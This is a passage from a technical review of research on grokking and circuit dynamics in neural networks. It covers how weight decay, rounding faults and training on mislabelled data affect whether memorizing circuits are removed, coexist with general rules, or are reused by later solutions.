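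In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) later offered a different explanation of why weight decay usually seems necessary, based on rounding. To compute the loss, a program exponentiates the model's scores and adds them up. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves exactly 1. So once the correct answer's score is far enough ahead of the others, the computed loss and the gradient for the correct answer are both exactly zero. Without weight decay, the scores keep growing until this happens, and learning stops.

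Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. With this change, networks with two hidden layers grokked on three standard tasks without regularization, in settings where they stayed at chance with the usual loss. Their weight norms rose substantially as they generalized.

When Nanda and colleagues trained the modular adder without weight decay, the rule never formed. The run may have failed because learning stalled, rather than because the network had no pressure to replace its memorized table. Nanda's team computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, but Prieto and colleagues found that higher precision only postpones the stall, and on small datasets it may not postpone it long enough.

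Prieto and colleagues also found that after a network fits its training data, most of the gradient points toward scaling up the existing weights, which raises the scores but changes no answers. When they removed that part of the gradient, networks generalized without a long memorizing phase first. They argue that weight decay mainly opposes this scaling and prevents rounding errors. On their account, the delay in grokking is mostly time spent inflating the scores, whereas Nanda and colleagues attribute it to the table's lingering influence.

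*When Data Falls Short* (2025) challenges the efficiency theory. It reports that student networks, which learn to imitate another network, grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norms rose continuously. The paper concludes that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is fundamental to grokking.

The evidence shows that a network can generalize without weight decay, but a rising norm is weaker evidence against the efficiency theory than it appears. A circuit's efficiency is the score it produces for a given norm, and without decay the scores grow along with the norm, so a network could move to a more efficient circuit while its total norm rises. Settling the question would require comparing the norms of the two circuits at equal scores.

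Barron and colleagues repaired the rounding fault without changing the loss function, which makes the comparison cleaner. On a modular task with squared numbers and no decay, the standard calculation reached 61% test accuracy before it hit the rounding limit and a single spike in the loss cut accuracy to 23%. The repaired version continued smoothly to 85%. On the same task with weight decay, the repaired version reached 100%, but the two experiments also used different values for AdamW's small constant, so decay may not account for all of the last 15 points. On addition modulo 31, with decay throughout, the repair sped up grokking and raised final accuracy from an average of 94% to 100%.

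The same fault explains the bursts of instability that Nanda and colleagues suspected of acting as a hidden regularizer. According to Barron and colleagues, the bursts occur because AdamW adapts to near-zero gradients and then takes an oversized step when gradients that had rounded to zero suddenly return. The bursts disappeared after the fault was repaired.

Weight decay still makes a large difference in ordinary training runs. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) reports that all 24 networks trained with weight decay grokked, compared with only one of 24 trained without it. The tasks included modular arithmetic, bracket matching and interpreting simple commands.

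None of this shows what happens to the old circuit without weight decay. With λ at zero, the decay formula leaves an unsupported weight unchanged. The table can then lose influence only if gradients happen to dismantle it or if the rule's scores outgrow the table's. Prieto et al. and Barron et al. base their conclusions on accuracy and the size of the weights and scores, so their networks may have generalized with much of the table still in place.

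### Late collapse and circuit survival

Networks that generalize without weight decay may also lose that ability later. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a network with three layers of weights on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps. Without weight decay, test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and later fell to around 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. With a decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell only slightly. That decay is weak, but at the learning rate they used, the decay formula implies that an unsupported weight halves about every 139,000 steps, a small fraction of the run. This collapse differs from ungrokking because the training set never changed. The rounding fault is an unlikely cause, since the network used 64-bit arithmetic and a loss without exponentials.

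The old memorizing circuit does not seem to have come back. Early in training, the first layer's neurons responded to patterns that looked like noise. After the collapse, some responded to patterns that looked like particular digits. The network had apparently started memorizing in a new way, and a few of its weights had grown extremely large.

Prakash and Martin also report that test accuracy on modular addition collapsed from 97% to 68% on average. In their abstract, they call both collapses a return to chance, but chance would be 10% for digits and below 1% for addition. They do not give the optimizer or the weight decay for the addition run, so the result is little evidence about whether decay would have prevented the collapse. Martin created the diagnostic tool that their explanation relies on, although the accuracy figures do not depend on it.

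The rule's three frequencies dominated the network's average scores both before and after the collapse, and the strongest wave grew about sevenfold. In the embedding, however, the share of those frequencies fell from 89% to 12%. The generalizing circuit survived the collapse and was larger than before, but other parts of the network had apparently grown enough to outweigh it on many pairs.

Xu has proposed a general account of which circuits survive to the end of training. Xu takes the last several weight updates and finds the few directions in which the network is moving most. In this account, a circuit linked to one of these directions survives if the movement along it is much stronger than along the next strongest. If movement along another direction becomes similarly strong, the two directions can mix, and the circuit may be lost. Weight decay can also destroy a circuit when the loss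 curves too gently in its direction to resist the shrinkage. Xu suggests that memorizing circuits are lost this way.

Under both this suggestion and the efficiency theory, a circuit disappears once the loss no longer depends on it enough to offset decay. But Xu calls the survival criterion a heuristic and leaves its derivation to separate notes, and none of the paper's eight tests checks whether it predicts if an identified circuit will survive. The method can also miss superseded circuits because it relies on a matrix of recent updates, which Xu calls "a local diagnostic, not a historical record". If training has stopped adjusting a table, the table will not appear in that matrix, whether or not it is still in the weights.

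## The case for coexistence: networks that memorize exceptions and follow the rule

Most data are less regular than modular addition. English forms "jumped" from "jump" but "went" from "go", and no rule gives the capital of France. A network has to memorize such cases to get them right, however well it has learned the rule.

A memorizing circuit may persist for two reasons. First, if it still lowers the training loss, gradients keep rebuilding it as weight decay shrinks it. Second, without weight decay or a similar pressure to remove it, even a redundant circuit may stay. A network should keep stored answers mainly for the exceptions if they persist because they are useful, but for the regular cases too if they persist only for lack of pressure.

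### Training on wrong answers

In *To Grok or not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) created exceptions by giving some training examples the wrong answer. Their main network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and learned addition modulo 97 from half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. In the central experiment, 35% of the training examples, roughly 1,600, had random answers. No rule predicts these answers, so the network could fit them only by storing each one separately.

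Without regularization, the network reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones. It also learned the rule, answering nearly all the test pairs correctly.

To see whether the same neurons did both jobs, Doshi and colleagues used a quantity from physics called the inverse participation ratio. The rule works with waves, so the weights of a neuron that serves it should rise and fall regularly as the input number goes from 0 to 96. A Fourier transform splits these weights into frequencies. If *s*ₖ is the share of the total squared strength that belongs to frequency *k*, then

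inverse participation ratio = sum over all *k* of *s*ₖ²

The ratio is 1 if a single frequency has all the strength, and 1/*n* if *n* frequencies share it equally. Weights that store arbitrary answers have no dominant frequency, so their ratio is low. Each neuron has three sets of weights, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the answer, and the researchers averaged the ratio over all three.

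The neurons fell into two clusters, one with high ratios and one with low. The researchers then deleted neurons one at a time, in two orders. When they began with the lowest ratios, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong answers but remained accurate on the test pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs. When they began with the highest ratios, test accuracy fell while the network went on reproducing the wrong answers. Together, the two results show that different neurons carry the rule and the memorized answers. One order alone might have shown only that some neurons matter more than others.

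In networks with little or no weight decay, the division of labour is imperfect because the low-ratio neurons also cancel small errors in the rule's waves. This correction affects the loss but rarely changes the network's answer.

### From coexistence to inversion

Doshi and colleagues varied the amount of data, the share of wrong answers and the strength of regularization, and sorted the resulting networks into phases. With 35% wrong answers, the main phases are:

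| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 90% or more | 90% or more | No regularization |
| Partial inversion | 70% to 90% | 90% or more | Weight decay of 5 |
| Full inversion | Below 70% | 90% or more | Weight decay of 15 |
| Memorization | 90% or more | Below 90% | Too little data for the share of wrong answers |
| Forgetting | Falls to chance | Rises to 100%, then falls to chance | Weight decay of 20 |

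"Inversion" means the network does better on the test pairs than on its own training pairs. In full inversion, training accuracy settles near 65% because the network gives the true answer even to pairs it has only seen with a wrong one. In the forgetting phase, decay shrinks all the weights toward zero and destroys the rule as well. Very strong dropout causes a different failure, "confusion," in which the network neither generalizes nor fits all its training data.

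The scores for mislabelled training pairs show the competition directly, with one peak at the true answer and another at the wrong label. Without weight decay, the wrong label's peak is higher. With moderate decay the two are about equal, and with strong decay the wrong label's is very small.

With regularization, the network first fits all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and generalizes. It later drops the wrong answers, and training accuracy falls abruptly. Weight decay can therefore remove a memorizing circuit that still lowers the training loss. A circuit survives only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the decay on its weights. This extends the efficiency argument to circuits that do different jobs. However, the decay here was very strong. At the learning rate used, settings of 5 and 15 shrink every weight by 5% and 15% per step, compared with 0.1% in the modular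 adder of Nanda and colleagues, although the runs with stronger decay lasted only 2,000 steps.

### Removal and silencing behind the same accuracy

Under weight decay or dropout, networks in full inversion have almost no low-ratio neurons. Doshi and colleagues describe this as converting memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. But they compared finished networks trained with different amounts of regularization, which shows that fewer memorizing neurons remain, not that any particular neuron switched from memorizing to generalizing. Dropout probably favours the rule because the rule has redundancy that stored answers lack. It needs only 49 frequencies, so several of the 500 neurons can carry the same frequency, and the rule still works when dropout switches some of them off.

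BatchNorm, a common network component, produces the same accuracies in a different way. It rescales each neuron's activations to a standard range and then multiplies them by a learned weight. Doshi and colleagues trained networks with and without it on data in which 20% of the answers were wrong, and the distribution of ratios was about the same in both. With BatchNorm, the low-ratio neurons remained even when the network fit none of the wrong answers. BatchNorm had learned small weights for these neurons and large weights for the periodic ones.

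So two networks can both follow the rule everywhere, even though weight decay has removed the memorizing circuit from one and BatchNorm has largely suppressed it in the other. If later training raised the BatchNorm weights again, the second network might recover the wrong answers it had memorized without relearning them.

The pruning test can reveal memorized answers that accuracy doesn't show. In partial inversion, deleting the periodic neurons made the network reproduce more of the wrong answers, so it had memorized them even though the rule outweighed them. In full inversion under weight decay, the same deletion brought back very few wrong answers.

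This contrast between regularizers may not carry over to other networks. BatchNorm worked together with the noise from small-batch training, which itself discourages memorization, and a similar component called LayerNorm did not suppress the memorizing neurons. BatchNorm never produced inversion in networks with three layers of weights. Weight decay was more dependable, producing full inversion in those networks, in small transformers and on handwritten digits, though for the digits the researchers could not identify the generalizing neurons.

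### How cleanly the rule and the memories separate

Later experiments found more mixing. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the answers wrong. They used ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, whereas Doshi and colleagues had mostly used neurons that square their input.

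Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network was almost perfect on the test pairs, while a network built from the discarded frequencies reproduced many of the wrong answers. Deleting whole neurons, ranked by the inverse participation ratio or by a more general measure of strength, improved test accuracy much less. Many neurons evidently carry parts of both the rule and the memorized answers. In a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output weights raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong answers it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

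*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports an even larger gap. Networks trained with 30% wrong answers got only 0.40% of held-out sums right, which is worse than guessing. Idealized networks built from the frequencies and timings in their weights got 95.8% right. In the trained networks, the memorized answers overwhelm the rule, so a generalizing circuit can also be present while having little effect on the output.

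Liu and Lu's filter, like the idealized networks, cleans up the rule as well as isolating it, so the intact networks may have computed a much rougher version of the rule. The scores of the two filtered networks also do not add up to those of the original.

### When the rule comes first

In grokking, the memorizing circuit forms first. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found the opposite order in a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Of its 40,000 training sums, 5% had an answer that was wrong in every digit, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473.

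The researchers tracked the first digit of the network's answers. By step 4,000, this digit was correct for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although the training data gave only wrong answers for them. After step 5,000, the network began to switch to the wrong answers. By the end of training, at step 12,000, it reproduced nearly all of them and still added unseen numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues then looked for the correct answers inside the trained network by applying its final output step to the activations at each of its four layers. This technique, called the logit lens, shows what the network would have answered at that layer. For mislabelled sums, the third layer gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized digit about 10% of the time, which is roughly chance. At the last layer, the correct digit had fallen to about 0% and the memorized digit had risen to about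 100%. The network was still working out much of the correct sum and then overriding it. A model with about 500 million weights, trained from scratch on the same task, showed the same pattern.

Changes in individual neurons seem to produce the override. For 3536 + 4028, the network had memorized 6108 instead of 7564. One influential neuron normally responded to certain sums, including those between 7,000 and 9,000. Its response to this pair fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 after, while its overall pattern of responses stayed much the same. When the researchers restored the activations from before memorization in the higher layers, the network lost most of the memorized answers but still added correctly.

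The researchers also tested whether recall of the memorized answers depends on the general circuit or works independently of it. They used a second task with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The network must identify the mentor to answer a new question, but it could in principle recall a memorized wrong answer without doing so. When the researchers erased the information that identified the mentor, recall of the wrong answers suffered, though less than accuracy on new questions. Recall therefore depends partly on the general computation.

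Du and colleagues also mapped the connections each circuit uses and found that the memorizing circuit often contained the general one. This is weaker evidence, at least for addition, because the memorizing circuit there uses a very large share of all the connections and would contain much of almost any other circuit.

In these networks, an early circuit stays in use because it still answers 95% of the training examples correctly, and later training builds on it. Its answers are now useless for the mislabelled sums, but weight decay cannot remove the circuit for those sums alone, because the same weights are needed for all the others.

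A network can also gradually lose a rule it learned early. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained transformers on an artificial language in which any of 50 words in one class could be followed by any of 50 words in another. The largest network had learned this pattern by step 300. To test how well it generalized, the researchers gave it artificial words whose internal representations lay between those of real words. By step 76,000 its responses to these had deteriorated, and later in the 500,000-step run it no longer predicted the second class even after an artificial word at the centre of the first. Its predictions for held-out pairs of real words also got worse, though they remained fairly good.

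The two results probably differ because the rule determines the answer more precisely in one task than in the other. In the artificial language, the rule only narrows the next word to 50 candidates, while a memorized sentence supplies the exact word. Memorization therefore predicts the training data better than the rule does, and it supersedes the rule circuit. In the addition task, by contrast, the rule already gives the exact answer to every correctly labelled sum.

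The order of learning may also depend on how training presents the data. Liu and Lu found that their networks fitted the wrong answers slightly before the correct ones when every step used the whole training set. They argue that every step then pushes the network toward the same wrong answers, whereas with small batches the push keeps changing. They report a similar effect on handwritten digits, but that network matched only 10.87% of the wrong labels after the first pass, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes.

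### Whether the surviving memories are redundant

One detail of the pruning test helps to decide between the two arguments for coexistence. When Doshi and colleagues deleted the periodic neurons from a network trained without regularization, accuracy fell sooner on the correctly labelled training pairs than on the mislabelled ones. If the remaining neurons had stored answers to all the training pairs, accuracy on the correctly labelled pairs should have fallen no sooner. The network seems to have kept mainly the answers to the mislabelled pairs, even without weight decay to remove the others.

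The loss function may explain this. Doshi and colleagues used squared error, which penalizes scores that are too high as well as too low, so the rule and a stored copy of the same answer cannot both contribute at full strength. The loss that Nanda and colleagues used has no such limit, so redundant answers might last longer under it. The sign circuit of Chughtai and colleagues, which agrees with the rule and takes little to maintain, is still the clearest example of a redundant circuit that stays.

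Wrong answers are an extreme kind of exception because remembering them never helps on new data, whereas remembering correct but rare examples can. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, build on Vitaly Feldman's argument that when many kinds of case are rare, a model has to memorize single examples to generalize as well as possible. They trained networks to add the values of three pictured symbols. Ten symbols appeared only once in the training data, and the test combined two of them in a single sum.

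A network that processed each picture separately had a test loss of 0.18 without weight decay and 2.87 with a weight decay of 0.5. Its training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0245. Weight decay had removed memories that the network needed for new combinations. But memorizing was not sufficient, since a network that mixed the three pictures from its first layer onward had a test loss of about 23 with or without weight decay.

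Language models also seem to rely on stored material of this kind. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed weight components associated with memorization. The models became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic but retained their general logical reasoning.

Such memories are useful, but finding them alongside a general rule in a finished network is not, by itself, evidence that an early circuit persisted. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analysed models whose training labels mostly follow a rule, with a fraction of random labels that they call facts. A simple linear model could not both learn the rule and memorize the facts well at any strength of regularization. Some very wide models could, because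 one component of their internal representation aligned with the rule and the remaining components could store the facts. Stronger regularization steadily worsened recall of the facts. The loss in these models has a single lowest point, so the same mixture of rule and facts is optimal whatever the model learned first.

Researchers would have to follow the memories through training to establish that they persist. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, tracked a network's outputs while it learned a sine curve with one stretch shifted upward by 0.8. Early in training, the output on that stretch was about 0.65 above the unshifted curve. It fell to 0.43 as the network learned the rest of the curve, and later recovered toward 0.8. Sabatelli interprets this as the network partly learning the exception, losing some of it while learning the rule, and then relearning it,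 much as children may say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. The dip was deepest when only 2.5% of the examples came from the shifted stretch.

If this is right, memories that look old may be partly relearned. But the sine curve averages about −0.70 on the part of the stretch where Sabatelli measured, so a network that output zero everywhere would already be about 0.70 above it on average. The network may have produced the early reading because it had not yet learned the curve, not because it had learned the exception. Of the four curves Sabatelli tried, the only one that did not produce a noticeable dip is positive on that stretch, which fits this simpler explanation.

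## The case for reuse: later solutions built from parts of earlier ones

Most circuits work in several steps, and a later computation may need some of the same ones. On the reuse view, training keeps those steps and replaces the rest. Under the removal and coexistence views, a circuit is instead lost or kept as a whole. Memorization can reuse a general circuit in the same way, as when a small transformer stored wrong sums on top of a circuit that added correctly.

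Reuse is harder to demonstrate than removal. Researchers have to show that the same weights do the same job in the earlier and later circuits, not just that both circuits occupy the same layer at different times. Whether the later circuit needed the earlier one to form is a separate question.

### Two strategies that share a layer

The most detailed evidence comes from Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. Each training sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a query picture for the network to label. The characters came from 12,800 classes with 20 handwritten versions each. Each class kept the same label throughout training, and one of the two labelled examples always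 belonged to the query's class.

The network can therefore find the example that matches the query and copy its label, a form of in-context learning that works even when the labels are new. Alternatively, it can recall from its weights which label belongs to the query's class. Unexpectedly, the trained networks recalled the right label only if it appeared somewhere in the sequence. When it did not, even a much longer run gave the right label only 0.08% of the time, against 0.008% for guessing.

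Copying and recall give the same answer on ordinary training sequences. To tell them apart, Singh and colleagues used a test they call Flip, which swaps the two labels in the sequence. If character X had the label 24 in training and Y had 25, the test shows X with 25 and Y with 24. When the query is another X, copying gives 25 and recall gives 24.

The network learned to copy first, and copying produced most of its early answers. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network had both strategies but relied steadily more on recall, which eventually determined nearly every answer on the Flip test. Copying itself also weakened, as shown by falling accuracy on a test with unfamiliar labels, where recall cannot help.

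In the first step of copying, first-layer heads attend from each label to the picture before it, so that the label's activations carry information about that picture. Second-layer heads then attend from the query to the label whose information matches, and copy that label to the output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes such pairs of heads, which complete repeated patterns, and calls them induction heads. Recall also ends with second-layer heads finding a matching label and copying it, but in the first layer each label now attends to itself instead of to the picture before it. Singh and colleagues suspect that the first layer converts the label into a typical image of its class, which the second layer can compare with the query as before, but they could not verify this directly.

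They confirmed each layer's role by swapping layers between copies of the network saved at different points in training. When they put the final second layer into every earlier copy, the hybrids behaved like the originals after an initial flat stretch, including the rise and fall of copying, so changes in the second layer cannot have caused the switch. When they instead fixed the first layer at its state from one point in training and let the second layer keep changing, behaviour stayed as it had been at that point. The first-layer heads had changed function, which removed their half of the copying circuit, while the second-layer half was reused with its function unchanged.

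### Why the early strategy depends on the later one

The network can learn recall without first learning copying, even though copying looks like a step toward it. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the preceding picture, copying never appeared, but recall still developed on almost the same schedule.

Learning to copy depends on parts that form while the network learns recall. On sequences where the labels were random each time, so that only copying could work, a new network made very slow progress. When the researchers gave it a fixed second layer from the end of an ordinary training run, it learned to copy quickly. That layer had already been through a copying phase, which might have made it useful, so they repeated the experiment with a second layer from a network trained only on sequences that recall could solve. This layer also enabled copying,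 but only when they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training.

A likely reason is that half of the copying circuit barely lowers the loss on its own, as with other multi-step rules. On ordinary data, learning recall also trains the second layer, and copying then needs only a simple change in the first. Recall takes longer to learn because the network must learn thousands of associations. If recall forms too early, copying does not develop. Networks that had finished learning recall did not develop copying when they moved to ordinary data, and copying did not emerge with only 1,600 classes and five versions of each.

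These experiments also hint that the early strategy leaves a trace. The final second layer from an ordinary run could still support copying, whereas late second layers from the recall-only run could not. However, the two networks trained on different data, and the ordinary data allowed copying throughout training, so the difference may not be due to having learned the early strategy first.

Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition", and they reproduce it with four vectors, or lists of numbers. The vector **a** stands for the first-layer part of copying and **d** for the first-layer part of recall, while **b** and **c** stand for the second-layer parts that both strategies share. Gradient descent adjusts all four to minimize

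(*E*_copy + μ) × *E*_recall + α × ‖**a**‖² × ‖**d**‖²

*E*_copy is the squared error in the product of **a**, **b** and **c**, and *E*_recall is the squared error in the product of **d**, **b** and **c**. The number μ makes copying slightly worse than recall in the long run, and the last term penalizes the network for having both first-layer parts, **a** and **d**, at once. In the main simulation, μ and α were both 0.1. Recall was slower to learn because **d** had 160 entries, while **a**, **b** and **c** had 20 each.

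Because the two errors are multiplied, progress on either strategy lowers the loss. Perfect copying still leaves a loss of μ × *E*_recall, so **d** keeps improving, though more slowly. Once recall is perfect, the first term is zero whatever the value of **a**. Only the penalty then changes **a**, and its gradient is proportional to **a**, so **a** shrinks exponentially, as a weight does when weight decay is the only thing acting on it. The model contains no weight decay, and Singh and colleagues mention none in training their transformer. Competition for the same components can evidently remove a circuit too.

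In the simulation, copying rose quickly and then faded. Recall also worsened briefly just as copying became strong, and the researchers then found the same setback in the real network's loss.

If μ is zero, the model predicts that the faster strategy wins permanently. In the real task, copying may be at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of a character, while recall matches the query with a fixed label. To remove this disadvantage, Singh and colleagues used the same drawing for the query and its matching example. Copying then lasted to the end of training. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer, although copying fades so slowly in that model that it had not completely disappeared with ordinary data either.

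This order is the reverse of that in grokking. Copying works for any assignment of labels, while recall works only for the assignment in the training data, so here the more general strategy comes first and is later replaced by one that relies on memory. The exact sequence depends on the network's design. In two-layer networks without other components, copying emerged under only one of three ways of encoding position, and in some networks with extra processing layers it faded and later returned.

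### When the general solution lasts

The variety of the training data can determine whether an early general solution survives. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. They fixed a set of ten-state chains, and the network had to predict the next state in a sequence without being told which chain had produced it.

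It could do so by counting how often each state had occurred in the sequence, or, better, by counting which states had followed the current one. Both methods work on any chain. The network could also work out which training chain it was seeing and look up that chain's probabilities in its weights, which needs a shorter sequence but fails on new chains. The strategies appeared in an order that depended on the number of chains:

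| Chains in the training set | Order of strategies |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Counting single states, then memorized chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counting single states, then counting pairs, then memorized chains |
| More than about 7,000 | Counting single states, then counting pairs |

The lower boundary depends on how quickly the network learns pair counting relative to how quickly it memorizes. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of pair counting, the boundary roughly doubled, and when they sped up memorization by giving part of the network the identity of the chain, it rose about tenfold. The upper boundary seems to depend on how many chains the network can reliably store. It is less certain because no run can show that a strategy will last forever. Gibson and colleagues estimated it from how steeply the lifetime of pair counting increased with the number of chains,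 and a different extrapolation gave about 5,000.

In both pair counting and the memorizing solution that follows it, the first layer attends to the previous state. The second layer changes from looking up earlier occurrences of the current state to averaging over the whole sequence. In the character task, by contrast, only the first layer changed. Gibson and colleagues did not swap layers between saved copies of the model, so they show that the first layer does the same kind of work in both phases, but not that its weights are interchangeable.

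A layer's attention pattern may also persist through one transition and change at the next. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tracks a two-layer transformer that had to infer from examples which of three labelling schemes was in use. Its accuracy rose in three jumps, to 30–40%, about 75% and 100%. At the second jump, the first layer began attending to the labels in the examples while the second layer kept attending to the query. At the third, both layers changed, and attention to the labels moved from the first layer to the second.

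A specialized solution can also replace a general one, though the evidence below doesn't show what happens to the general solution's parts. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of inputs and noisy outputs. Each sequence followed a hidden linear formula drawn from a fixed set. The general solution is ridge regression, a standard way to estimate such a formula from data. The specialized solution weighs only the formulas in the training set. With 16 to 128 formulas, the networks moved toward ridge regression and then toward the specialized solution. With 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

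Carroll and colleagues explain this by a changing trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In the Bayesian theory they draw on, the preferred solution after *n* examples is the one with the lowest value of

*n* × loss + λ × log *n*

where λ measures how complex the solution is. Suppose that the specialized solution has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression and a λ that is 10 higher. The simpler solution then wins until *n*/log *n* reaches 1,000, at about 9,100 examples, after which the specialized one does. As the theory requires, the measured complexity of the specialized networks rose with the number of formulas and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour began.

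The theory predicts that the specialized solution should always replace ridge regression eventually, but this did not happen when there were many formulas. This trade-off also does not explain grokking, where complexity falls. Carroll and colleagues compared the networks' predictions and complexity but did not identify circuits, so their results do not show whether the specialized solution reused any parts of the circuits behind ridge regression.

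### Two-step questions

Questions that combine two facts offer a more concrete case of reuse. A network may have learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, yet fail to give the year Barack's wife was born. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts of this kind and on some of the questions that combine two of them. After about 14,000 training steps, it fitted the training data but correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-fact questions. After about 50 times as many steps, it correctly answered almost all of them.

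In the finished network, the lower layers look up the middle entity, Michelle, and the upper layers use it to look up the year. Wang and colleagues found that the middle entity was already present at the fifth layer when grokking began, but its effect on the answer was small at first and grew during grokking. The network had apparently memorized the answers to two-step questions directly, then learned to use an intermediate result it was already computing.

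The architecture makes this reuse almost inevitable. The question is given as three symbols (Barack, wife, born in), and this type of transformer processes each symbol using only that symbol and the ones before it. Its activations at "wife" are the same whether the question is only who Barack's wife is or continues with "born in". Two-step questions can therefore use the lookup learned for single facts without any change.

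The second step does not benefit in the same way, because the upper layers cannot use the facts stored in the lower ones. The network has to store another copy, and it does so only for facts that appear as the second step of some training question. On questions built from facts it had seen only on their own, accuracy was still zero after two million training steps. The two-step circuit still needs less storage than direct memorization. The training data has nine two-step answers for every single fact, so memorization must store ten items per fact, while the general circuit stores at most two. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why the network eventually switches, in line with the efficiency theory, though they did not measure whether the memorized answers then disappeared.

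He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether grokking creates a new circuit. They used a transformer that applies the same weights repeatedly, so that both steps of a two-step question can draw on one store of facts. They withheld 5% of the facts from the two-step training questions. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 training steps, and over the next 200,000 it began to find the middle entity for the withheld facts as well. It did not learn to use that entity until about a million training steps. When the researchers instead included every fact in both positions across the two-step training questions, by 300,000 training steps the network was finding the middle entity for every question it answered correctly.

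He and colleagues conclude that networks with and without a long grokking phase follow the same path, and that grokking brings memorized facts into a path that training on the other facts has already built. They are probably right about the order of events, but their evidence doesn't establish that the path is the same. They checked whether the middle entity could be read from the activations between the layers, and two networks can share an intermediate result while computing and using it with different weights.

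Two of their other results limit how much one can infer from a late jump in accuracy. When the additional training questions used the withheld facts only as the second step, accuracy still jumped late, but the network answered without first finding the middle entity. A network with the intended circuit also had trouble with facts it learned afterwards. It could answer questions that used a new fact first and an old fact second, but not questions that used them in the opposite order.

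### Language models

Language models show signs of reuse, although the evidence there is mostly observational. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which encode the task that a set of examples illustrates, such as naming a country's capital. In seven Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads and lost that behaviour as the new one grew, but no function vector heads became induction heads.

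This could mean that induction helps build the later mechanism, as Yin and Steinhardt speculate. It could also mean that such heads do both jobs and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided. Removing induction heads during training would help distinguish between these explanations, but Yin and Steinhardt leave that experiment to future work.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked individual neurons in the circuit that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the key to the cabinet is". A Pythia model with a billion weights handled agreement well by step 2,000. Its behaviour changed little after that, even as the circuit changed. Two attention heads carried the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb early in training, and a different head did so later. Many of the neurons feeding those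 heads stayed the same. Of the 21 neurons that accounted for at least half of the effect at step 18,000, 18 were still in the corresponding set at the end of training.

Other circuits changed more. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in one model the two strongest early induction heads lost nearly all of their induction behaviour, and only about a third of the circuit that first formed overlapped with the final one. Components can also stay active after they stop being useful. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), two heads that helped with a task early in training were hurting performance on it by step 32,000, when removing either one improved the result.

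### Whether shallow circuits merge into general ones

A stronger version of the reuse view holds that general circuits are built from memorizing ones. Soon after the discovery of grokking, an online forum post proposed that gradient descent strengthens a circuit each time it helps with a training example, so circuits that help with many examples outcompete those that help with few. Two stored answers might combine into one circuit that handles both, and such circuits might combine again, until a single one computes the rule. Under this proposal, sudden spikes in the training loss are the moments when circuits merge.

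One commenter argued in reply that in grokking the general circuit forms from scratch. A task like modular arithmetic may have only two good solutions, a memorized table and the general rule, with nothing useful in between. The commenter agreed that gradual merging probably describes most other networks, including language models, and suggested that this is why their loss curves are smooth.

For the small mathematical tasks, the evidence suggests that general solutions are not built from memorized ones. In the sparse parity networks of Merrill and colleagues, the neurons that formed the final circuit had been largely inactive during memorization. In the modular adder, the rule developed alongside the memorized table, and it computes sums by rotation, which doesn't use the table's answers. The closest case to reuse is the transformer that used one memorized sum to answer the same sum with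 its numbers swapped, but nobody has shown that this shortcut developed into the rule. The rounding fault that Barron and colleagues repaired is also a simpler explanation for the loss spikes.

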